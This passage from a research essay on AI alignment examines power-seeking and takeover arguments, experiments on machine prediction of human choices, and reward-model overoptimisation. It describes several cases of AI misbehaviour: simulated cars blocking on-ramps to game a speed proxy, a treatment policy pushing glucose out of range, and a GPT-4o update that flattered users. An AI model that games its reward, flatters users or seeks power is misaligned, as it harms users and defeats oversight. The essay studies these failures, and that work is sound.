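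The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argued from this kind of competition in *AI Survival Stories*, claiming that people will build AI workers to promote the welfare of some humans over others, and that nearly any goal gives a machine a reason to seek power. Svarc answered that nation-states also favour some people over others and come into conflict, yet nobody infers from this alone that they will destroy humanity. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always seek more. The argument works only if seeking power is the best plan for a wide range of plausible goals even when it destroys humanity, and Svarc finds no defence of that claim.

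Cappelen and colleagues sympathise with this but note that states keep the peace partly by deterrence, which requires opponents of comparable strength. People might have no way to deter a vastly more powerful machine. They also suggest that people might keep replacing machines, take what they produce and frustrate most of their goals. They break the risk into three probabilities: that a machine seeks power and survival, that people treat it very badly, and that catastrophe follows if both happen. If each were one half, the risk from this route would be one in eight. They claim only that such considerations make successful alignment less likely, which is much weaker than saying that conflict normally results from unrelated goals.

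### Whether a typical optimised outcome is bad for people

Zero correlation doesn't by itself imply disaster. When a machine's scores are unrelated to ours, its favourite option is on average as good for us as a random one, as the best-of-1,000 calculation showed. In the pessimistic argument Carlsmith describes, a slightly wrong utility function may agree with the true one over a small set of options, but not over a much larger one. The machine's top choice from the larger set is then no better for people than a random option, and if random options are worthless, the future will be too.

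Whether a random choice is worthless to people depends on the options available to the machine. A machine that picks a restaurant without regard for your taste will get you an average dinner. If it picked the same way from all possible arrangements of the matter on Earth, a typical result would kill you. Suppose people need twenty conditions to survive, such as breathable air and a tolerable temperature, and each holds in a tenth of the arrangements, independently of the others. Then only one arrangement in $10^{20}$ would support human life.

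But a machine would start from the world as it is, rather than choose an arrangement at random, and change the parts that get in its way or that it can use. A machine with modest aims would leave most things alone, which is a much better outcome than a random arrangement. Starting from the existing world hardly helps, though, if the machine always benefits from a little more matter and energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect machines like this because a large mixture of preferences probably contains at least one that nothing can fully satisfy. Carlsmith replies that they haven't shown that machines will have so many different preferences, or that the insatiable one would outweigh the rest.

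In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the idea that people could survive by being useful to a machine. They discuss the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought that a machine that loved simplicity would value humans because they are good at simplifying things. They test this idea with the example of a machine that loves symmetry. Human bodies are fairly symmetrical, but the machine could make far more symmetrical objects out of the same atoms. Even if it prized human symmetry in particular, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using few resources. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection to the hope that a machine devoted to truth would keep people around to discover truths.

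The best evidence for this view is how people treat farm animals. Factory farms optimise for cheap eggs and meat, so they keep vast numbers of chickens, many in terrible conditions and some with breasts so heavy that they can't walk. This didn't require anyone to hate chickens. Campaigns for better treatment exist because some people care about the chickens themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that there would be far fewer cows if people could make beef more cheaply without them. But rats and pigeons have done well in cities, which nobody built for their benefit. Optimisation by indifferent humans has had mixed results for other species, though human technology is nowhere near its limits.

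The argument also tends to assume that one machine does all the optimising. Cappelen and colleagues compare this with a world of many powerful machines. Suppose each machine has a 30% chance of being on humanity's side. People would have a 30% chance of surviving with a single machine, whereas many machines that bargained with one another might leave people with about 30% of the resources. The result could be much worse if the machines fought instead, or if the hostile ones could easily kill everyone.

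The premise does not hold for some values. Carlsmith notes that a person who mostly wants to prevent suffering has less reason to fear an arbitrary optimised world, since a universe full of paperclips contains no suffering. A machine could also be "nice", meaning that it cares somewhat about how things go by other people's standards, whatever they are. Such a machine might share few of our tastes and still leave us a good life, though Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that this kind of niceness is itself a narrow target.

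The premise is plausible for most people's values when a machine has open-ended aims, can rearrange almost everything and faces no serious opposition. It is much less plausible for a machine with limited options. A program that can only reorder tomorrow's deliveries would do its job badly if its preferences were unrelated to ours, and the delivery company would replace it.

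## Experiments on how well machines predict human choices and judgments

Researchers can test whether machines can predict what people want by hiding some human choices from a machine, having it forecast them, and comparing its forecasts with what people did. This tests one reading of the claim that human preferences are too complicated for machines to model, namely that they are too jumbled to predict.

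Many of these studies score a forecast by the probability $p$ it gave to the choice the person made. The score is $-\ln p$, averaged over all choices, so lower is better. A forecaster who always gives each of two options a 50% chance scores 0.69.

Take a gambler who chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, a task psychologists call a two-armed bandit. A standard account of learning, the Rescorla–Wagner model, keeps an estimate $V$ of each slot machine's value and updates it after every reward $r$:

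$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(r - V)$$

If both estimates start at 0.5 and $\alpha = 0.5$, a payout of 1 from the first slot machine raises its estimate to 0.75. The noisy-choice formula with $\beta = 2.5$ then gives a 65% chance that the gambler plays it again. The forecast scores 0.43 if he does and 1.05 if he switches.

### Centaur

The best-known experiment of this kind tested Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built a dataset called Psych-101 from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. It describes each person's session in plain text, including the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what they got for it. To make Centaur, the researchers trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices of 90% of the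 participants, and kept the other 10% for testing.

They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with 14 models from cognitive science and statistics, including Rescorla–Wagner-style learning models. They also tried it on experiments that Psych-101 doesn't contain:

| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
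| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Bandit with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to what the person did, compared with 57% for the cognitive models and 56% for Llama. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. However, the comparison somewhat disadvantaged the cognitive models because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit a separate set to each person, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

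People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so no model can predict their answers perfectly. Binz and colleagues estimated the best score this randomness allows in two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between money now and more money later. Centaur beat that estimate, which was possible because the estimate doesn't account for the context of each answer, while Centaur can use patterns in a person's earlier answers. When Centaur had to predict each answer separately, it only matched the cognitive models and got about halfway to the estimated best score. Much of its advantage in these two experiments therefore came from using the same person's earlier answers.

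For the modelling claim, the comparison with human forecasters matters more than the one with cognitive models. One of the experiments comes close to providing it. People predicted how another player would act in four economic games, where the other player was either a person or an artificial agent with matched statistics. In the forecaster's place, Centaur was right about the humans 64% of the time and about the artificial agent only 35% of the time. The people in the original study also predicted humans more accurately than the agent.

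### Whether Centaur uses the task or only the pattern of answers

Xie and Zhu soon objected in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that the model's accuracy might come from regularities in the sequence of choices. If someone has pressed J nine times in a row, J is a good guess for the tenth press, whatever the experiment is about.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur understands instructions, using the four tasks where it did best. They deleted the instructions in one condition and replaced them with an order to answer J every time in another. In both conditions, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the choices, it still beat the cognitive models on two of the four. They concluded that Centaur doesn't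 truly understand instructions.

That conclusion is too strong for the first condition. In one of Liu and Ding's tasks, about planting trees, the text without instructions still shows that the person turned down a tree and would have earned 50 points by accepting it. Anyone could work out the rules from a page of this. The order to answer J is a better test of whether Centaur follows instructions, but Centaur's training rewarded it only for predicting participants, who never saw that order. Centaur also did significantly worse in all three conditions than with the full text, so it was using some of what they removed.

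In a later study of more experiments, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and then removed different kinds of information from the text. In the most informative condition, they kept the layout and the choices but replaced what people saw and the feedback they got with generic placeholders. The models lost 75.7% of what they had learned, and their forecasts became worse than chance. Part of the drop may have occurred because the edited text was unlike anything in the training data, but a model that relied only on the sequence of choices would have lost very little.

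They also shuffled the order of the trials. Shuffling made no difference in a task with independent trials, but it did where earlier answers determined what came next. Shortcuts therefore probably explain some of the accuracy in some tasks, but they don't explain most of it.

### Forecasting the next choice and acting like a person

Suppose a gambler plays one of two slot machines for 55 rounds, notices that it has stopped paying, and plays the other for 45. A forecaster who always predicts a repeat of the last choice would be right 98 times out of 99, but would never switch machines if it played in the gambler's place.

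Namazova and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in Centaur. They used a bandit task in which one option pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two swap after 50 rounds. The choices came from a simulated Rescorla–Wagner learner, not from people, and Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did. But when Centaur played by itself, with only its own earlier choices to go on, it adapted weakly to the swap and in some runs never adapted, while Llama played more like the learner.

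The same team also ran the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they find out. Centaur didn't reproduce this effect. Binz and his co-authors had reported success on that task because Centaur, playing alone, averaged 54.1 points against 52.8 for people and explored about as much overall. A model can evidently match people's average performance without responding to the situation as they do. The team also used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was new to Centaur and requires people to work out a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people do, and a specialised model was better than Centaur at both predicting people's choices and playing.

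A forecaster in an experiment learns after every round what the person did, which corrects its mistakes. A machine that plans a year of someone's life in advance on their behalf gets no such correction, and an early mistake about what the person would do affects everything that follows.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur can't lead to a theory of cognition because it proposes no mechanism of thought. That is a serious objection if the aim is to explain the mind, but it has little bearing on whether machines can model human preferences, since an unexplained prediction can still be right. Science (2025) reported a more relevant criticism, that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. Those are failures of prediction, because a good model of a person should also reproduce the person's limits.

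### Experiments unlike the ones in the training data

On familiar experiments, larger models and more data barely improve the forecasts, as we would expect if human preferences were too irregular to predict. Oh and Gobet found that each doubling of the training data helped less than the one before, and that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their own reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. Training on human choices improved the score by 0.19 on average, about ten times as much as going from the smallest model in a family to the largest.

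The likely reason is that the models were close to the limit of what anyone could predict from that kind of data, though the training method may have limited them instead. The eight models that Oh and Gobet could compare fairly scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on familiar experiments, but between 0.79 and 1.03 on eighteen new ones. On the new experiments, the larger models did clearly better, with no sign of levelling off.

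Training on human choices also generalized to new experiments less well than Centaur's own results suggest. All fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one on familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones. A small model that predicts behaviour well in 160 experiments may predict it poorly in the next one, and a general language model may do better. Collecting more data of the same sort may therefore not be enough to fix the problem, but these results aren't what one would expect if human behaviour were unpredictable in principle.

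These new experiments are all psychology experiments, in which people do tasks such as sorting cards or choosing between sums of money, and understand the options. Accurately predicting choices in a three-armed bandit task is only weak evidence that a machine can predict choices between whole futures, because there are no real cases of those choices to check predictions against.

### Predicting one particular person

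A model can do well on average with little information about any individual. If 60% of people prefer tea, a machine that predicts tea for everybody is right 60% of the time, but it makes the same prediction for Omar as for his neighbour. To serve Omar well, it has to predict where he differs from other people.

Park and colleagues (2024) tried to build simulations of specific people, often called digital twins. They interviewed more than 1,000 people and gave a language model each person's interview. According to *The AI interviewer*, the resulting agents reproduced the participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, nearly as reliably as the participants themselves did when they retook it two weeks later.

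It makes sense to compare the agents with people's own consistency, since a machine can't be expected to predict a person's answers better than that person can repeat them. But the comparison can overstate how much the machine knows about individuals. Suppose people repeat 80% of their answers, an agent predicts 68% correctly, and a guesser who always picks the most popular answer gets 60%. The agent's score is 85% of people's own consistency, but the guesser's is 75% without any knowledge of the individuals. Knowing the individual could have added 20 percentage points to the guesser's score, and the agent gained 8 of them.

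Questionnaire answers are also easier to predict when the interview covers similar topics. A harder test is to predict what someone will do from their choices in a quite different situation. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 261,551 choices made by 591 people living in the United States. The twelve tasks were of four kinds: bandits, trade-offs involving risk or delay, problems about categories and estimates, and social games about fairness and cooperation. Each participant did tasks of two kinds, and the model used a person's choices in one task to predict their choices in another task.

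These are the scores when the two tasks were of different kinds:

| Task to predict | Untrained Qwen3-14B | Centaur baseline | Cross-Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.883 | 0.828 | 0.787 |
| Trade-off | 0.735 | 0.802 | 0.720 |
| Categories and estimates | 0.819 | 0.875 | 0.809 |
| Social | 1.181 | 1.204 | 1.160 |

Cross-Centaur, which was trained specifically for this, did best every time. In a check, its gains depended on being given the right person's choices, so something about an individual carries over from one task to another. But the gains were small. In the social games, the typical probability given to the person's actual choice rose from 30.7% with the untrained model to 31.3%, and in the bandit tasks it rose by about four percentage points. The Centaur baseline did worse than the untrained model on everything except the bandit tasks.

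Perhaps the way Omar gambles has little to do with how generous he is. If so, no forecaster could predict his generosity from his gambling, and the low ceiling on accuracy would be due to people rather than the forecasters. That would only partly reassure someone who wants a machine to look after Omar's interests, because the machine would need to have seen him in many kinds of situation and would still have to guess what he wants in others.

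### Judgments on which people disagree

Developers usually test a reward model by showing it two answers to the same question and checking whether it gives the higher score to the one a person preferred. Since people disagree about which answer is better, even a perfect model of their preferences would fail some of these checks.

The rate at which people agree with each other is often taken as the ceiling, but the two are not the same. Suppose a share $q$ of people prefer the first answer. Two people picked at random agree with probability

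$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

whereas a model that always sides with the majority is right with probability $q$ or $1-q$, whichever is larger. If $q$ is 0.8, people agree with each other 68% of the time and the model can be right 80% of the time. So a reward model can match people more often than they match one another without having any special insight.

The rate at which people agree with each other doesn't determine the highest accuracy a reward model can reach. Suppose two people agree on 75% of comparisons on average. If half of the comparisons are unanimous and the other half split people evenly, the best possible accuracy is 75%. If every comparison splits people about 85 to 15, the best possible accuracy is 85%. A reward model that scores 75% would have the best possible score in the first case and be ten points below it in the second. To distinguish the two cases, developers need many people's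 judgments of the same pair.

A model gets the top score by siding with the majority on every comparison. If the same 10% of people are in the minority each time, the model is right about 90% of judgments but wrong about every judgment those people make. More accuracy of this kind wouldn't help them. They would need a model that identifies whose judgment it is predicting, or one that reports how opinion is divided.

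Moral judgments across cultures are an obvious place for machine predictions to fail. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on data from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people all over the world decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Centaur had not been trained on these data, but it predicted the decisions better than Llama did. This is good evidence that a machine can pick up regularities in moral judgment. But a single score for the whole sample could hide a failure in some countries. If 95% of the answers came from places where a model was right 80% of the time, and the other 5% from places where it was right only 50% of the time, no better than chance, its overall accuracy would still be 78.5%.

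There is some reason to expect such failures, since Binz and his co-authors write that Psych-101 leans heavily towards people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. A fair test would report results for each country separately and compare the model's accuracy there with how well local people predict one another.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

A model can predict a person's choices correctly while mistaking the reason for them, and the mistake shows only when circumstances change. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment, all of whom happen to work in family medicine. An assistant that had noticed only the speciality would predict these choices perfectly, but its predictions would fail once the patient needed a surgeon.

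The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose by combining a deep value, such as justice, avoiding harm or respect for tradition, with a shallow preference, such as formal or informal address. Ashkinaze and colleagues took six of the deep values from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and five from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. For the shallow preferences, they had GPT-4o propose candidates, asked people to rate how shallow, neutral and widely applicable each one was, and kept the best 20.

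A model first reads a series of choices by one user, who might always pick an assistant that avoids harm and speaks formally over one that is fair and speaks informally. Then the pairing switches:

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Examples (the user always picks the first) | Avoids harm, formal | Fair, informal |
| Test (the model predicts the user's pick) | Avoids harm, informal | Fair, formal |

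The model's prediction in the test shows whether it has carried over the value (the first option) or the manner of speaking (the second). The settings range from healthcare to customer service, and the number of examples from 5 to 40.

Across nine models and more than 100,000 answers, the models carried over the deep value only 30% of the time, and every model did so less often than chance. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family. Telling the models to go by the deep value raised the rate only to 33%, and letting them reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because they focused on the surface features. The rate varied by value, from well under a third for keeping promises to 51% for tradition.

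The most revealing result is that the number of examples made no difference. The rate was about 30% whether the models saw 5 examples or 40. Bayes' rule explains why this had to be so for an ideal reasoner. Let $V$ be the hypothesis that the user cares about the value, $S$ the hypothesis that the user cares about the style, and $D$ the examples. Then

$$\frac{P(V\mid D)}{P(S\mid D)} = \frac{P(V)}{P(S)}\cdot\frac{P(D\mid V)}{P(D\mid S)}$$

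Both hypotheses predict every example equally well, so the last fraction is 1 and the examples don't change the odds. The benchmark therefore measures what a model assumes about people before it has any relevant evidence. Omar's orders present the same difficulty, because they fit several accounts of what he likes. The model would learn more from one choice between a harmless informal assistant and a harmful formal one than from any number of examples that fit both hypotheses equally well.

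This also means that the test has no right answer. Many people choose software because they like its manner, and a model that expects this isn't obviously mistaken. Ashkinaze and colleagues admit that predicting the value isn't always reasonable, and they suggest paying more attention to differences between models than to the raw score. In one of their checks, people predicted the choice that fitted the value 91% of the time, but they had been told which value the user held. Without a score for people who saw only the examples, it is hard to tell whether 30% is low.

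Language models also did well when someone told them the values involved. They were weaker at guessing that a value was behind a pattern of choices, and may guess this less readily than people would. The test used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are well behind the best ones of 2026, so newer models may behave differently. The result still shows that average accuracy can mislead, because a model that had learned the style and a model that had learned the value would have scored exactly the same on the examples.

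### Choices people would take back

These experiments are evidence against the claim that human preferences are too complicated for machines to model, if modelling means predicting them. Machines can predict the choices of people they have never encountered, often better than specialised scientific models can, and larger models do better on unfamiliar experiments. The evidence is thin for single individuals, people unlike the majority, and outcomes that nobody has yet had to choose between. The claim could still be defended in these important cases, but weak forecasts there don't show that machines can't predict them.

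Even perfect forecasts would also leave a gap between what people choose and what they value. Ashkinaze and colleagues take their idea of a deep value from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished what people want from what they want to want. If Omar orders coffee because he can't refuse the waiter, but wishes he had ordered tea, a model trained like Centaur would learn to predict coffee, and its score would get worse if it predicted tea. Such training rewards a model for predicting people's mistakes as much as their preferences.

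Researchers could test forecasts of considered judgments in much the same way. They would ask people a question, give them time and arguments on both sides, ask again, and score the machine on how well it predicted the second answer. But a person who heard the arguments in a different order might give a different second answer. Even if the machine correctly predicted the answer for each order, that wouldn't show which one the person really prefers.

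## Experiments that optimise a learned model of human preferences

A reward model that agrees with people on most ordinary comparisons may still fail under hard optimisation. Researchers can test this by optimising outputs to score higher and higher on the model and measuring whether people still like them. This is expensive because it takes a huge number of human judgments.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a large reward model in place of people. They used this model, which had 6 billion parameters, to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and scored the results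 with the large model, treating its score as the true reward.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, they had the language model write $n$ answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they trained the language model itself to write answers with higher proxy scores.

To measure how far the answers had moved from where they started, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the optimised one with probability $\pi(y)$, then

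$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed. If the optimised model gives only a tenth of the original answers, each ten times as often as before, it is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. For best-of-$n$ sampling it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the start, these curves fitted the true reward:

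$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much the first steps help, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gains. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

### Where the true reward peaks

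The slope of the best-of-$n$ curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the true reward peaks at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

At twice that distance, all the gains are gone. Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ as an illustration. The peak is at $d = 2.5$, where the KL divergence is 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers:

| Answers to choose from | True reward |
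|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.02 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers. After its peak, the benefit declines slowly and would take about 200 billion answers to return to zero. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point than sampling can, so it can do more damage in practice.

The decline also shows that the proxy's errors weren't only independent, normally distributed noise, because the true reward would then have kept rising. Gao and colleagues think it declined mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length well past the point where it helps.

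One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy model picked "A sponge" from ten answers. That answer had a true reward, meaning the score from a large model, of 0.48. The proxy picked a sentence about tornadoes from a hundred answers. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the true reward fell to −0.34. The proxy picked an answer about potholes from 30,000, and its true reward was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Few people would agree that the pothole answer is better, so the "true" reward in these experiments is only a rough guide to what people want.

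### How far more data and larger models move the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. In the best-of-$n$ formula, halving $\beta$ doubles both the peak reward and the distance at which it occurs. More data also helped, although proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help.

When Gao and colleagues replaced their language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, even though a more capable agent might be expected to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. They tried only these two sizes, and neither model could manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can.

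Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true reward, as scored by the 70-billion-parameter model, that best-of-$n$ sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers.

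This peak rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The pattern held for every proxy size, and when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted about as well, but $M$ and $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse.

So the peak does rise with more data, but very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 1.4. Aouad and colleagues also prove a ceiling on the improvement in a simplified model:

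$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the KL divergence the developers allow, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given question. When data is the limiting factor, doubling the ceiling means raising $M$ to roughly its fourth power, for instance from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The formula also suggests how hard to optimise: ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

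The proof assumes that the quality of one response reveals nothing about the quality of another, which is too pessimistic for human preferences. The experiments don't rely on that assumption, but they didn't use human judgments or reinforcement learning.

It also matters which comparisons developers collect. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) relates the loss from using a proxy to the proxy's average squared error, but it assumes that the errors average to zero, which would not hold for a proxy with a steady bias towards long answers. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), errors about the best answers matter far more than errors about the rest. A proxy that is wrong about the best answers can look fine under light optimisation and then fail badly as the KL divergence grows. One that ranks them correctly is good enough to train on. This fits the $2\varepsilon$ bound,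 which requires accuracy only for the agent's chosen outcome and the best one.

Overoptimisation also occurs when developers train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the true reward. Collecting fresh labels during training helps. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that $k$ rounds of labelling add $\beta d \ln k$ to the final reward, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows overoptimisation but helps less each time.

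### Correlations that disappear under optimisation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) trained a few self-driving cars in a traffic simulation to improve the flow among human drivers. The true reward was less total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. The two are correlated when people drive normally. But the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved quickly while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely.

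Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this pattern. They start with an ordinary "base" policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. An objective counts as a proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition therefore excludes objectives that had no positive correlation with the true reward to begin with, and mediocre results that earn at least as much true reward as the base policy.

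Their remedy is to penalise the new policy for straying from the base policy. They prove that, with gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2$ is another measure of how far the policy has moved. It penalises rare events much more than the KL divergence does, because it averages how many times more frequent each situation has become, while the KL divergence averages the logarithm of that number. A situation that has become 1,000 times more frequent counts as 1,000 in the first average and about 7 in the second.

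They also apply the penalty to the situations a policy leads to, not just to its individual actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked almost normal at each dose, but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

These are the median true rewards, with the best penalty of any kind they tried:

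| Task | Base policy | Proxy without a penalty | Proxy with the best penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |

Optimising the proxies without a penalty gave much worse results than the base policy in every case. Adding a penalty led to improvements with the same faulty proxies, and in two cases the results nearly matched training on the true reward. However, the table shows results for the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a developer normally can't observe. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train the chatbot on the true reward because the large model that supplied it could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

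Researchers disagree about how much it helps to add a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did no better than stopping training early. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that training with a KL constraint stayed stable, while training without one could overoptimise when updates were larger. Both results support keeping the model near its starting policy, whether through a KL constraint or early stopping.

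### Mistaking means for ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies an error that more data of the usual kind wouldn't fix. In its example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, an assistant should cook them more often, but if she only wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream.

They prove that even slight confusion of this kind can be disastrous, using an example with three states. In everyday terms, suppose an ordinary day is worth 0 to a family, a packing day −1 and a one-day holiday 100. The family must spend the day before a holiday packing, and after each holiday they wait 100 ordinary days on average for the next chance. If they go whenever they can, they average $99/102$, or about 0.97 a day.

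Suppose an assistant sees how readily the family packs and infers that a day of packing is worth 5. It estimates that going on holiday is worth about 1.03 a day and packing forever is worth 5 a day, so it has them pack forever. The true value of packing forever is −1 a day, the worst possible result.

Standard reward learning can produce this error because people choose with the future in mind, but the method assumes their choices show only what they enjoy at the time. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps, the method learns how promising each state is instead of how good it is in itself. Their theorem about slight confusion covers only their example, but they expect similar failures wherever the things people want are rare and the steps towards them are unpleasant but easy to repeat.

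### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The release was complete on 25 April, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined badly. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

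The usual tests didn't catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI later admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

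Nobody measured a curve here, so we can't tell whether OpenAI had gone past a peak or had given the wrong signal too much weight. Either way, the episode shows a gap between the labels people give and what they want, which Gao and colleagues say their experiments leave out. A model that predicted thumbs-up ratings perfectly would have given the update a high score. But the testers noticed something wrong before the release, and OpenAI recognised the problem within days, so the preference against flattery was hardly too complicated to detect.

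### Whether these failures show that preferences can't be approximated

Overoptimisation is evidence that a particular approximation fails when it is optimised strongly, but not that human preferences are too complicated to approximate, because it also happens when the preferences aren't human or complicated. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the preferences to be learned were those of a network with 6 billion parameters. That network is itself a machine, so a machine can represent its preferences exactly. In the holiday example, the preferences consist of three numbers.

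These experiments partly support the strongest reading of the modelling claim, that no learned approximation holds up under hard optimisation. As that reading predicts, true reward rises and then falls when a fixed proxy is optimised. But better proxies withstand more optimisation, and best-of-$n$ sampling can go well past the peak and still leave people better off than at the start.

Showing that no realistic amount of data would be enough requires a theorem like the one in Marklund and colleagues' 2026 paper on catastrophe, which gives a minimum number of bits that a designer must convey about people's preferences before an extremely capable agent is safe. If a safe outcome scores at least 0.5 and optimising an unrelated objective typically gets 0.001, the minimum is about 4 bits divided by the chance that the agent could bring about any particular outcome. If that chance is one in a billion,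 the minimum is about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher, perhaps millions of terabytes.

The theorem assumes that knowing how much people like one outcome doesn't help predict how much they like any other, which comes close to assuming that preferences can't be learned. An extension lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes. The paper argues that this barely lowers the minimum, because the agent could reach either all the outcomes in a group or none of them. That seems doubtful for a group as broad as "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt", some version of which a capable agent could probably achieve in almost any circumstances. If so, the minimum falls to a few bits. A low minimum removes this reason for thinking that safe learning is impossible, though it doesn't prove that learning is safe.

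### What limits on optimisation change

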